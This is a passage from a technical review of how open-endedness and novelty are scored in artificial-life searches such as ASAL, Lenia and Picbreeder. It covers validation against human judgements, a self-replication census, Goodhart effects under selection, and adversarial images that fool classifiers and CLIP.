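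They also checked the spaces against human judgement. For each space, the computer drew 750 sets of six patterns and picked the most and least diverse sets in that space. One person saw the two sets side by side and clicked the more diverse one, or passed. Agreement with the space scored 1, a pass 0.5 and disagreement 0. The person made 50 choices for each combination of a space and a type of pattern.

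| Space | Agreement on localised patterns | Agreement on spreading patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-Fourier (texture) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Elliptical-Fourier (outline) | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Lenia-Statistics (activity) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| BetaVAE (whole image) | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Patch-BetaVAE (central crop) | 0.89 | 0.38 |

With 50 choices, a score above 0.64 is significantly better than guessing and a score below 0.36 is significantly worse. No embedding space did well on both localised creatures and patterns that fill the grid. The outline formula matched the person's choices almost perfectly on the creatures but did no better than guessing on the grid-filling patterns.

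The most surprising result is BetaVAE's agreement score of 0.10 on localised patterns. Since a pass counted as half, the person must have chosen the set BetaVAE rated less diverse between 80% and 90% of the time. This may be because an autoencoder has to encode the creature's position to reconstruct the whole image, while a person judging diversity would probably ignore position. Patch-BetaVAE, which uses a crop centred on the creature, scored 0.89. The crop also shows finer detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but it suggests that one choice about how to prepare the image can raise a space's agreement with the person from very low to very high. These scores come from a single judge, and another person might have agreed with different spaces.

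### Changing only the encoder

In further experiments, Etcheverry and colleagues kept the search the same and swapped the encoder, which they trained on new patterns as the search found them. They measured the variety of localised patterns in the outline space and that of spreading patterns in the activity space, following the person's choices above.

| Encoder | Localised patterns | Spreading patterns |
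|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders with 16 numbers | High diversity | Low diversity |
| The same basic autoencoder with 368 numbers | Low diversity | High diversity |
| Two contrastive encoders | Close to random search | Close to random search |

The first two rows are evidence that the choice of encoder matters. Both use a basic autoencoder with the same design and training, but a longer vector was enough to reverse what the search found. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that 16 numbers are too few to capture fine texture and that 368 are enough.

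A contrastive encoder learns to place altered copies of one image close together and different images far apart. In these experiments, its features changed drastically from one round of training to the next, so the search had no steady direction. CLIP was also trained contrastively, but ASAL keeps CLIP's weights fixed, so its features don't change during the search.

Their own remedy, HOLMES, searches in several spaces instead of one. It starts with one small autoencoder. When that network stops improving, HOLMES divides the patterns into two groups and trains a new autoencoder on each, and it repeats this until there are 23 networks. Each learns to describe its own kind of pattern, and the search takes turns among the spaces of the networks that haven't been split further. HOLMES found more variety than random search among both localised and spreading patterns, with slightly fewer weights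 in total than the single autoencoder it was compared with. After 10,000 extra runs, it had also found creatures that emit smaller patterns, which the original Lenia paper had left as an open question.

A user can also steer HOLMES. After each of its 11 splits, a simulated user gave about six scores, rating each group by how many patterns of the preferred type it contained. This was enough to increase the variety of whichever type the user preferred. Etcheverry and colleagues conclude that no single kind of diversity is correct, and that a discovery tool should learn several kinds and let people choose.

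The Lenia experiments show that a search can look successful in its own space while missing most of the variety in another, so a comparison by eye is weak evidence that the choice of embedding doesn't matter. They don't refute Kumar and colleagues, though. Etcheverry and colleagues deliberately built spaces that describe different things, and trained their networks only on Lenia. CLIP and DINOv2 both learned from enormous collections of web images and may well be more alike than a formula for outlines and a formula for textures.

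### Learning the space from the simulation or from the web

Leniabreeder, a system for evolving Lenia creatures, can measure novelty by either a hand-defined or a learned standard. In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) describe it as an application of quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind.

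The hand-defined version uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the descriptor space into a grid and keeps the best creature in each cell. A user might choose average colour as the descriptor and speed as the measure of quality. The search then looks for the fastest creature of every colour, and in Faldor and Cully's runs it filled 38.5% of the colour grid. With mass and velocity as descriptors and steady movement as the measure of quality, it filled 52.2% of the grid. Colour counts as novelty because the user chose it as the descriptor, so the standard is easy to inspect and change.

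The learned version uses AURORA, an algorithm that trains an autoencoder on the creatures as the search finds them. The autoencoder compresses a crop centred on the creature into eight numbers. The creature's descriptor is the average of those numbers over the later frames of the run. Faldor and Cully tried several measures of quality, including how little the eight numbers change over time, which favours stable creatures.

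They argue that changes in the eight numbers reflect meaningful changes in structure "rather than superficial image noise". Compressing the crop's 3,072 numbers into eight does discard a lot. But an autoencoder learns by reducing its reconstruction error, so training favours keeping whatever affects many pixels at once, including the colour of a large body. Some colour changes are real changes in the creature, because the three colours in this version of Lenia display three separate layers of cells.

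Orientation and size are clearer problems. Faldor and Cully acknowledge that their network is not invariant to rotation or scaling. Lenia's ring-shaped neighbourhoods are the same in every direction, so a rotated creature is the same creature for anyone studying behaviour, but it can still enter the population a second time.

AURORA's population seemed to keep diversifying. Its estimated information content rose steadily, and new creatures were still entering after a million evaluations. Faldor and Cully calculated that estimate with the search's own autoencoder, so they added a check that doesn't depend on the network, the average variance of the pixels across the population, which also rose. But colour, size and orientation all affect pixels, so this check can't separate surface variation from other kinds of variation.

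Learning the space from the simulation has the advantage that all eight numbers describe differences that occur in Lenia. CLIP learned to distinguish the subjects of web images, and most of those distinctions are irrelevant to a cellular automaton. A space learned from the simulation can also adapt when unfamiliar forms appear. Faldor and Cully think this brings AURORA closer to open-ended evolution than MAP-Elites, whose grid cannot gain new cells. Learning the space may not require expert examples. In the experiments by Reinke and colleagues, the autoencoder that learned during the search did as well as the one trained on Chan's creatures.

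Each time the network retrains, all the distances change, so a creature that was earlier too similar to its neighbours may later count as new. This makes a steady flow of new entries hard to interpret, because some of them may result from changes in the network. CLIP's weights stay the same, so scores from different runs are comparable. Kumar and colleagues also expect CLIP's varied training images to give it an advantage over an autoencoder, but they did not include one in their comparison.

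Changing how a search ranks creatures may matter less than changing the embedding space. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, the 2025 successor to Leniabreeder, Lorantos and Spector kept AURORA's autoencoder and rewarded creatures for stability, for distance from the average embedding, and for being in a sparsely filled region of the space. Over 50 trials of each method, the variance of the embeddings was 1.103, compared with 1.093 when the search rewarded stability alone.

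That is a gain of less than 1%, measured in the same space the search was trying to spread out in. Training this kind of autoencoder also pushes the variance of each embedding number towards 1, whatever the creatures look like, which may hide real differences. The only measure of variety or complexity that didn't use the autoencoder was the compressed file size of the creatures' frames, which fell by about 1%. Lorantos and Spector interpret this as a sign of more modular structure, but it could equally mean that the creatures were slightly simpler.

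### Keeping the count separate from the search

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026), a study in simulated robotics, has a cleaner design. It starts with a network, pretrained on recorded behaviour, that moves the robot differently depending on a vector of 50 numbers. The search alters this vector instead of the thousands of weights in an ordinary control network. The study counts different behaviours on a separate grid of 50 × 50 cells with hand-chosen descriptors, such as the pattern in which a walking robot's feet touch the ground.

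The methods that searched through network weights almost completely failed on the hardest tasks, where random changes to a robot rarely earn any reward, but the pretrained vectors still led to many successful behaviours. Bendib and colleagues also tried two pretrained models. They could compare all these methods fairly because they all used the same grid.

The pretrained space affects only where the search explores, not what counts as new, so this isn't a test of the encoder in ASAL's sense. But a researcher could apply the same arrangement to ASAL by running one search with CLIP and another with DINOv2, then counting the results in a third space chosen beforehand, such as one based on outline and speed. Etcheverry and colleagues did much the same when they compared autoencoders in the outline and activity spaces.

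### Why agreement between encoders isn't enough

If the nine-number test showed that CLIP and DINOv2 found nearly the same creatures, that would be evidence of reliability (repeated measurements, or different instruments, give similar results), but it wouldn't establish validity (the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure). Two encoders that both respond strongly to colour will give high novelty scores to a frozen simulation with a changing palette, and those scores will be misleading if the purpose is to study behaviour.

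*AutoQD* (2025) introduces a method for learning behaviour descriptors in robotics, and tests their reliability by running the same robot controllers repeatedly and measuring how much each controller's descriptor varies. In most environments, its descriptors varied far less than those of the other methods, often by orders of magnitude. This matters because a search can't make progress if the same robot looks new on every run. But a descriptor that recorded the colour of each robot's paint would also be perfectly stable, and it would contain no information about how the robots move.

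A simple model shows how far reliability and validity can diverge. Let A and B be the scores that two encoders give to a simulation:

$$A = v + b + e_A, \qquad B = v + b + e_B$$

Here v is the novelty that matters for the purpose, b is a surface effect that both encoders respond to, and the two e terms are errors peculiar to each encoder. If these parts are uncorrelated and the two errors have equal variance, then

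$$\mathrm{corr}(A,B) = \frac{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(A,v) = \frac{\sigma_v}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

where σ² is the variance of each part. With variances of 1 for v, 3 for b and 0.5 for the errors, the encoders correlate with each other at 0.89 but with the novelty that matters at only 0.47. Without the surface effect, the encoders would agree less, at 0.67, yet each would correlate with that novelty at 0.82. Choosing the pair of encoders that agree best can therefore mean choosing the worse pair.

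Similarly, in Lenia, the two trained autoencoders that Reinke and colleagues compared did about equally well, but neither could encode fine texture. Their agreement could not have revealed this weakness, because they shared it. CLIP and DINOv2 have less in common, since only CLIP learned from captions, but both learned from web images and neither was trained to follow a simulation's behaviour. They may therefore also share weaknesses that their agreement would not reveal. The same is true of text encoders.

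Testing validity requires a standard outside the encoders, such as people's judgements or a known difference in what the simulations do. The test in which one person compared sets of Lenia patterns used such a standard, and it exposed a fault in BetaVAE that a comparison with a similar autoencoder would probably have missed.

Disagreement between encoders is more informative than agreement. In the model above, an encoder's correlation with v, the novelty that matters, can't exceed the square root of its correlation with the other encoder. If the scores from CLIP and DINOv2 correlated at only 0.25, neither could correlate with v at more than 0.5. The nine-number test is therefore worth running even though agreement wouldn't validate CLIP.

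## Whether high scores go with anything beyond appearance

A valid open-endedness score should predict something that was not used to compute it. Kumar and colleagues' aims for ASAL suggest three checks. High-scoring rules should replicate more often than low-scoring ones. Systems in which new forms grow out of old ones should score at least as well as systems that keep starting over. People who watch high-scoring simulations should keep seeing new things. One published comparison addresses the first check directly, and one experiment is relevant to the second. Nobody appears to have published the third check for ASAL's scores.

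### A census of self-replication

Yin tested all 262,144 Life-like rules for self-replication, using three levels of detection.

At the first level, a program ran each rule for 256 steps on a 64 × 64 grid, from random starts with 15% and 35% of the cells alive. Every 64 steps, it split the live cells into connected groups and counted two groups as the same pattern if one was a rotation or reflection of the other. A rule passed if the number of groups kept rising or if the same pattern appeared at least three times.

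At the second level, Yin ran 1,000 of the passing rules for twice as long. The third level tested whether a pattern's own structure causes the copying. The program placed one pattern alone on an empty grid, checked that it multiplied, and then repeated the run, deleting one cell each time. A rule passed if at least half of these deletions prevented the copying. HighLife's replicator, for example, grows into eight separate patterns when placed alone, but into only one when a cell is deleted.

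| Level | Rules tested | Rules that passed | Estimated share of all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns multiply | 262,144 | 20,152 | 7.69% |
| They still do in a longer run | 1,000 | 978 | 7.52% |
| Deleting one cell usually stops them | 978 | 203 | 1.56% |

The strictest estimate leaves out some plausible replicators. Of the 978 rules at the third level, 571 had patterns that multiplied alone but usually survived the loss of a cell. Including those would raise the estimate to about 6%. Another 119 rules had patterns that multiplied only alongside others, and the program couldn't test the remaining 85.

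Yin then compared each rule's first-level result (yes or no) with its ASAL open-endedness score. The rank correlation was −0.002 (p = 0.24).

A rank correlation with a yes-or-no label is easier to interpret as a probability. Let q be the share of rules labelled as replicating, and let A be the probability that a random replicating rule has a higher ASAL score than a random non-replicating one. If there are no ties among the scores, then

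$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,q(1-q)}\;\Big(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)$$

With q = 0.0769, the correlation could not exceed 0.46 even if every replicating rule outscored every non-replicating rule. A correlation of −0.002 means that A is 0.498, so a replicating rule outscores a non-replicating one almost exactly half the time. The comparison covers every rule in the substrate, so the size of the correlation matters more than its p-value.

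### How to read the null result

The labels are a weak point. Yin reran the first-level test for 512 steps on 2,500 rules that had passed and 2,500 that had failed. Nearly all of the passing rules passed again, but so did 66% of the failing ones. Requiring four increases instead of three reduced the latter share to 40%. If the sampled rules were typical, between 44% and 69% of all Life-like rules would pass the longer test, compared with 7.69% in the census. The second level therefore adds little, because most rules that failed the first level could pass it too.

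The first level also counts things that few people would call self-replication. Yin treats the Game of Life as a known positive, but random starts in it leave many static two-by-two blocks that formed separately rather than by copying one another.

Random errors in the labels would weaken a correlation, but they couldn't easily hide a strong one. If the longer runs gave the true labels and the errors were unrelated to the ASAL score, then with the stricter threshold, 96.3% of the rules labelled as replicating would replicate, and so would 40% of the others. The gap in average rank between the labelled groups would then be 56% of the true gap (0.963 − 0.40). With the original threshold, it would be 34%. Correcting for this would change A from 0.498 to 0.496 with the stricter threshold or 0.494 with the original, both still close to chance (0.5).

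Labeling errors that correlate with the score could hide more. The census covered 256 steps, while the ASAL scores cover 2,048, so copying that starts at step 1,000 can affect a rule's score but not its label.

The labels do carry information about how the rules behave. In a sample of 300 replicating and 300 non-replicating rules, the number of live cells changed from step to step by an average of 21% of the grid in the replicating rules, compared with 34% in the others. A statistical model that combined this measure with four others had an 85% chance of ranking a random replicating rule above a random non-replicating one. Unlike CLIP, the model had the advantage of being fitted to the labels. Still, its success makes it unlikely that the labels are too noisy to predict.

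A more serious limitation is that a rank correlation can miss a relation that isn't monotonic. If every replicating rule scored between the 40th and 60th percentiles, the correlation could be zero even though the score was strongly related to replication. Something like this is plausible, because frozen rules can't replicate and should score low, while a rule whose copies fill the grid with a repeated texture might get a middling score. Yin writes that many self-replicating rules look repetitive and score low, in which case others must score high enough to balance them.

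The coefficient also combines sparse and dense rules. Replication is most common among rules in which 15–25% of the eighteen cases produce a live cell, but far more rules have a proportion near one half, so a relation among the sparser rules might not show up in the coefficient. Reporting the share of replicating rules in each tenth of the ASAL ranking, separately for sparse and dense rules, would show whether there is such a relation and whether replicating rules are concentrated at the top, which matters most to someone using the score to choose rules. By chance, about 1,000 of the 13,107 rules in the top 5% would be labelled replicating. Yin could also compare the scores of the 203 rules that passed the deletion test with those of the rules that failed it, since the published correlation uses only first-level labels.

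Even perfect labels would test only for replication, which is not the same as open-endedness. In the rule B1357/S1357, a cell is alive if an odd number of its neighbours were alive one step earlier. On a large enough grid, any starting pattern eventually becomes eight separate copies of itself. But two patterns pass through each other without either affecting the other's future, so they can't compete, and nothing evolves. A simulation could also keep producing new structures without any of them copying itself.

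The null result therefore supports only the conclusion that someone looking for replicators among the Life-like rules gains nothing, on average, by preferring the higher-scoring of two rules. Yin calls the requirements for replication and for visual diversity orthogonal, but one coefficient can't establish that. The result is about what one would expect from an encoder that receives only still images, and it doesn't show that high scores are due to surface variation.

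Turney (2020), in *Measuring Behavioural Similarity of Cellular Automata*, placed the same 262,144 rules in a space where nearby rules behave similarly. For a broader comparison, a researcher could check whether rules that are far apart in CLIP's space are also far apart in Turney's. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues planned to compare their own dynamics-based measure with scores from neural networks, but postponed this because preliminary runs were inconclusive at their sample size.

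### New targets for Lenia

Testing whether new forms build on old ones is harder, because it depends on a whole sequence of forms. The most relevant experiment uses ASAL++, in which Baid and colleagues added a second model, Google's Gemma-3, to ASAL. A person writes the first prompt, and ASAL searches for a Lenia simulation that matches it. Gemma-3 receives a video of the result and writes the next prompt. ASAL then resumes its search from the best parameters found so far.

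Baid and colleagues tried two variants. In Evolved Supervised Targets, the simulation has to match only the newest prompt. In Evolved Temporal Targets, it has to match every prompt so far in order, each at its own point in the rollout. They ran both from nine starting prompts, including "a microbe" and "a pepperoni pizza". Each run had eight iterations of 2,000 search steps, and they computed the open-endedness score for the simulation each iteration produced.

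| | Newest prompt only | All prompts so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Lowest and highest average for a starting prompt | 0.044 and 0.058 | 0.037 and 0.057 |
| Mean change from first to last iteration | 0.009 ± 0.004 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Runs in which the score rose | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The variant with the higher mean score jumped between unrelated forms. In the run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", a purple glider appeared in the first iteration and was gone by the second, and later iterations looked nothing like earlier ones. The other variant was more coherent but showed no clear gain in score. In a run that began with "a microbe", the prompts turned to clusters and then to movement, and a single rollout showed a microbe-like structure becoming separate clusters that moved around.

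Anyone who chose between the variants by score alone would therefore choose the one whose forms didn't build on each other. The jumps didn't raise the score directly, though, because they happened between rollouts and Baid and colleagues computed the score within each rollout. The score contains no information about whether one iteration built on the last.

The second variant's lower score may reflect stalled or empty simulations rather than its coherence. The variant sometimes got stuck. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 repeated the word "fragment" in the last four iterations. In some simulations, the pattern vanished and never came back. Every blank frame after the first has a novelty of zero, so if about 6% of a rollout's frames were blank repeats, that alone could lower a score from 0.052 to 0.049.

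### Small differences and missing controls

The difference between the two mean scores is tiny. If every frame were equally far from its nearest earlier frame, a score of 0.052 would correspond to an angle of 18.6° and 0.049 to 18.0°. Most of the difference comes from a single starting prompt, "an extraterrestrial life", for which the variants averaged 0.0575 and 0.037. Without it, the means are 0.051 and 0.050.

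When the variants are compared prompt by prompt, the average difference is 0.003, with a standard error of about 0.003, so it could easily be due to chance. If other prompts varied as much, a study would need about 60 prompts, instead of nine, to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The gain of 0.009 in the first variant is better supported but still borderline. Baid and colleagues point out that it is more than two standard deviations above zero, but with only nine runs, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05. The gain is also only about 0.008 larger than the second variant's, with a standard error of 0.004 on the difference, so it is uncertain whether the first variant gains more than the second.

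The only baseline is the first iteration of each run. By the eighth iteration, a simulation has had 16,000 search steps instead of 2,000 and has a different prompt. Either difference could change the score even if the sequence of targets had no effect. One control would give ordinary ASAL 16,000 steps on the original prompt. Another would apply eight prompts from unrelated runs in random order. If the second control produced the same gain, Gemma-3's reading of the simulation's history would not have contributed to it.

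Baid and colleagues report one result for each starting prompt and variant, so the variation in score between repeated runs is unknown. They also used CLIP both to guide the search and to compute the score. Rescoring the same rollouts with DINOv2 would show whether the gain exists outside CLIP's space.

Surface variation needs a separate control. In the run that began with "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 replaced the pizza with "pulsating bioluminescence", a prompt that a simulation could match largely by growing brighter and dimmer. This run gained 0.017, one of the larger increases, though a single run can't show that brightness was the cause. Redrawing each rollout with constant brightness and a fixed palette, then rescoring it, would show how much of the gain remains.

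### Novelty to a viewer

Kumar and colleagues could reply that they set out to measure whether a simulation keeps looking new to a person, and that neither result tests this. A viewer may be bored by a grid full of identical copies and may not care how they arose. By that standard, a score could be unrelated to replication and still be right. ASAL can also search for replication with prompts. When Kumar and colleagues gave it "one cell" and then "two cells", it found a neural cellular automaton in which one cell becomes two.

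This is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the claim. The score would measure how long a simulation keeps looking new, not whether anything in it replicates or evolves. The claim about viewers also remains unproved, because Kumar and colleagues report no study in which people watched the rules run.

In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) generated 500 random cellular automaton rules with three cell states and labelled 46 of them by hand as interesting, meaning that they had visible, non-trivial structures. They checked whether several automatic measures ranked those rules near the top. The best measure, based on how well a small network could predict cells from their neighbours, placed 41 of the 46 in its top 100, compared with about nine for a random ranking. The result should be treated with some caution because the researchers chose the form of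 the measure partly by how well it did on the same labels.

The test should measure ranking rather than accuracy, because a method that called every rule uninteresting would be correct 91% of the time. Applying the same test to ASAL would require only labelled Life-like rules, because the scores already exist. But the judges would have to label whether new things keep appearing, since a rule can produce an interesting structure and then repeat it forever.

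People's judgments of novelty may have little to do with statistical distance. Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026), in *Estimating Image Creativity*, asked 11 people to rate the novelty of 45 web images on a seven-point scale, and scored the same images with an anomaly-detection program. The average ratings ranged from 1 to 5. From the lowest-rated group of images to the highest, the average anomaly scores were 0.64, 0.63, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.51, so the images that people found most novel were, on average, the least anomalous. This shows why the link between scores and human judgments of novelty needs measuring, but it isn't direct evidence against ASAL, because the program didn't use CLIP and the raters compared each image with everyday life instead of with earlier frames. Chhetri and colleagues also suspect that people avoided the top of the scale because they had no examples to calibrate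 it, which is a reason to ask viewers to compare two simulations instead of rating one.

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved simulated soft robots by having a vision-language model choose which of two moved more "adorably" or "weirdly". They drew every robot in the same red so that colour couldn't influence the choice, and they accepted a choice only if the model repeated it with the robots' positions swapped. When people made the choices instead, the robots evolved in broadly similar directions, but individual choices only partly matched the model's, and the people grew tired. An encoder's scores could likewise match viewers' judgments of a collection's general character but be unreliable for the close comparisons that determine a ranking.

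To test ASAL's claim, researchers could show viewers pairs of rollouts, without the scores, and ask which one keeps producing something new. With about 400 independent pairs, they could estimate to within five percentage points how often viewers agree with the score. Many of the pairs should show two active simulations, since almost any measure can tell an active simulation from a frozen one. Several people should judge each pair so that researchers can also measure how often viewers agree with one another.

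Viewers could also press a key whenever they see something new, so that their responses can be compared with the measured novelty of individual frames. For Lenia, some clips should show frozen simulations with a drifting palette. People may find the first few colours new and then lose interest. If the frames' measured novelty stayed high after viewers stopped pressing the key, that part of the score would be superficial even by the standard Kumar and colleagues chose.

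## What happens when a search selects for the score

An open-endedness score could mislead a search even if people who watched a random sample of simulations mostly agreed with it. A search keeps only the simulations with the highest scores. Some of these score highly because they produce a lot of genuine novelty and others because of surface variation, and the search selects for both equally.

This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Baid's team used the score only as a measure, since their search selected for matching prompts. Kumar and colleagues selected the Life-like rules with the highest scores.

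### The best of 262,144 candidates

Let each candidate's score be G + S, where G is its genuine novelty and S is the part due to surface variation. Suppose G and S are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero then represents an average simulation, not one without novelty.

The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 262,144 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a score of about 6.5. Because the two parts vary equally, each contributes half of the winner's score on average, or about 3.25.

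The surface part averages zero across all the candidates, but it adds 3.25 to the winner's score. Selection still helped, because the winner has far more genuine novelty than a typical candidate. But a search that could select directly for genuine novelty would have reached about 4.6, and around 150 candidates have genuine novelty above 3.25.

For other variances, the expected genuine part of a candidate with score m is

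$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid G+S=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_S^2}$$

The table keeps the variance of G at 1 and changes the variance of S.

| Variance of S | Winner's score | Expected genuine part | Expected surface part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 8.2 |

The highest winning score comes with the least genuine novelty. A researcher who switched to an encoder that responds more to colour could therefore see the best score rise while the selected simulations became less genuinely novel.

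Real scores don't average zero, so selection can change how much of the score comes from surface variation. That proportion starts at surface variation's share of the average score and moves towards its share of the variance as selection gets stronger. Suppose an average simulation scores 0.050, of which 0.045 is genuine and 0.005 comes from surface variation, and each part has a standard deviation of 0.005. Surface variation then makes up 10% of the average score but half of the variance. The best of 262,144 simulations would score about 0.083, and 26% of that would come from surface variation.

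Rankings near the top also become less reliable. With equal variances, the score's correlation with genuine novelty is 0.71 among all candidates, 0.35 among the top 5% and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising under stronger selection, even as its correlation with the measure tends to zero. The weaker correlation is still a problem for someone who wants to know which of two rules in the top 5% is more open-ended.

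The model takes its number of candidates from the Life-like rules, but it doesn't estimate how much of their scores comes from surface features. That share may be small because every rule has the same fixed palette. Similar rules also behave similarly, so they aren't independent draws.

### Heavier tails and trade-offs

Surface variation might produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution would. For example, most simulations in a substrate might flicker slightly while a few flash the whole screen in new colours.

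*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about language models trained on an imperfect reward, but it proves two theorems that apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. Both describe how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, this average falls back to that of the whole population. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and the true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

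The difference can be large even when the variances are equal. Suppose G is still normal with variance 1, but S follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. The best of 262,144 candidates then typically scores about 43, but its expected genuine novelty is only about 0.1, because the search has selected almost entirely for an extreme surface effect.

Novelty scores can't have a literally heavy tail, because one minus a cosine similarity never exceeds 2. But the Lenia averages were about 0.05, so a frame could score 40 times the average, and Kwa and colleagues count a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values. Because a search selects for the largest distances, anyone who redraws frames in new palettes to measure the effect of colour should report those as well as the average.

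The theorems also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. In artificial life, surface and genuine novelty could easily work against each other, since constant flicker may destroy the structures that would otherwise develop. Suppose S has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with G, whose standard deviation is still 1. The winner's expected genuine novelty is then −0.57, so the search does worse than picking a simulation at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term strong Goodhart for cases like this, where further optimisation does harm. For normal variables, this can happen only if the surface part varies more than the genuine part. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* includes a proof that selection otherwise still improves the goal.

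### Images evolved to fool a classifier

A search that creates new candidates can go much further into the tail than one that picks from a fixed list. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to maximise the confidence of AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used MAP-Elites to keep the best image found so far for each category.

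"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested two ways of representing an image. The first stored separate numbers for every pixel, and the second used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. CPPNs tend to produce symmetry and repetition. After 20,000 generations, the images stored pixel by pixel reached a median classifier confidence of 21.59%. For 45 categories, the search found an image above 99%, but most of these images looked like static. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. They were regular patterns that people wouldn't have matched to the categories without seeing the labels.

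Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. CPPNs can produce them. Picbreeder's visitors bred images from the same kind of network, and AlexNet's top label for those images was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The main difference was that AlexNet, rather than people, did the selecting. AlexNet only had to tell categories apart, so an image could score highly with a few distinctive features, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Repeating a feature often helped too, since erasing some of the copies usually lowered AlexNet's confidence slightly.

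Using several networks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three networks, and evolution still found images that scored above 90% for 231 categories. The overall median was 65.2%. In the normal model with equal variances, averaging three encoders with independent surface parts would cut the winner's expected surface part from 3.25 to 1.3 and raise its genuine part to 4.0. The gain would be smaller if the encoders shared weaknesses, as these classifiers did.

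Retraining had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network to put fooling images in their own category, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in that category, so it had partly learned to detect images generated by CPPNs. For a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

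Some of the evolved images do resemble their category once a viewer knows the label, and a selective art competition accepted a group of them. That success encouraged work on the Innovation Engine, a more hopeful use of the same method. It combines a search for varied candidates with a network that can recognise interesting differences between them. The first version again used CPPNs, MAP-Elites and 1,000 categories, so it rewarded confident matches to known categories and couldn't reward a kind of thing outside them.

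In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* (2016), Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to solid objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so a pattern that got high confidence from only one angle scored poorly. They then asked 23 people to rank three images by resemblance to a category: an object that the network had assigned to it with high confidence, one with moderate confidence, and one evolved for a different category. In the group's combined rankings, the object from the wrong category never came first. This result is better than the fooling images would suggest, but the questions used only categories in which evolution had succeeded, and people knew which category to look for.

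In the same experiments, letting the search change the background colour significantly raised the network's confidence, although the background isn't part of the object. Lehman and colleagues suggested that a network might recognise a fish only against a blue background. They also proposed running novelty search on the network's internal features instead of its categories, which is close to what ASAL later did with CLIP.

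### Whether newer encoders still accept such images

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP would match to many captions at once. CLIP gave ten famous paintings similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. One unrecognisable image, made by adjusting pixels with gradient descent, scored about 0.54 with all ten titles. Another scored higher than 99.9% of the real photographs in 25 categories. The newer encoders BLIP and SigLIP were also vulnerable.

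The weakness seems to come largely from how CLIP arranges its embeddings. Images and captions occupy separate regions, so even a good match scores only about 0.3, and an artificial image can get closer to the captions than any photograph. When Freiberger and colleagues shifted the two regions towards each other, the share of photographs that the existing artificial image outscored fell from 99.9% to 3.2%. A new image optimised against the shifted model still outscored 63%. The weakness affects ASAL's prompt-based search more directly than its open-endedness score, which doesn't involve text.

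One of their results does concern two images. They started from an ordinary picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, again to match many captions. The new picture still clearly resembled a natural image, apart from some odd patterns, but its CLIP similarity to the original was only 0.29. If the two were consecutive frames, the second would have a novelty of 0.71, about 14 times the Lenia average, although the search didn't select for distance between them.

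This result shows that the problem can occur, but not how likely it is in artificial life. The search could alter every pixel separately and used CLIP's gradients, whereas a cellular automaton has to produce its frames by following a rule. The tests left out DINOv2 and encoders tuned on human judgements, so it is unclear how much better those would do.

### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues found suspicious images in a system that didn't select for a novelty score. In their version of Picbreeder, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro by default) chooses which of 15 CPPN images to breed from. After 20 generations, it publishes one image to an archive that later sessions can build on. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions.

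They scored the archives in three ways:

- Visual coverage is the measure of spread described earlier, the largest distance from any image to the nearest of 100 centres.
- Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to text. Gemini writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and a text encoder embeds the captions.
- Semantic recall measures how well the archive depicts 1,824 common objects. For each object's name, the program finds the best-matching image, and it combines these matches into one number.

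| Who chose the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Semantic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.089 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.080 |
| Model, default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.087 |
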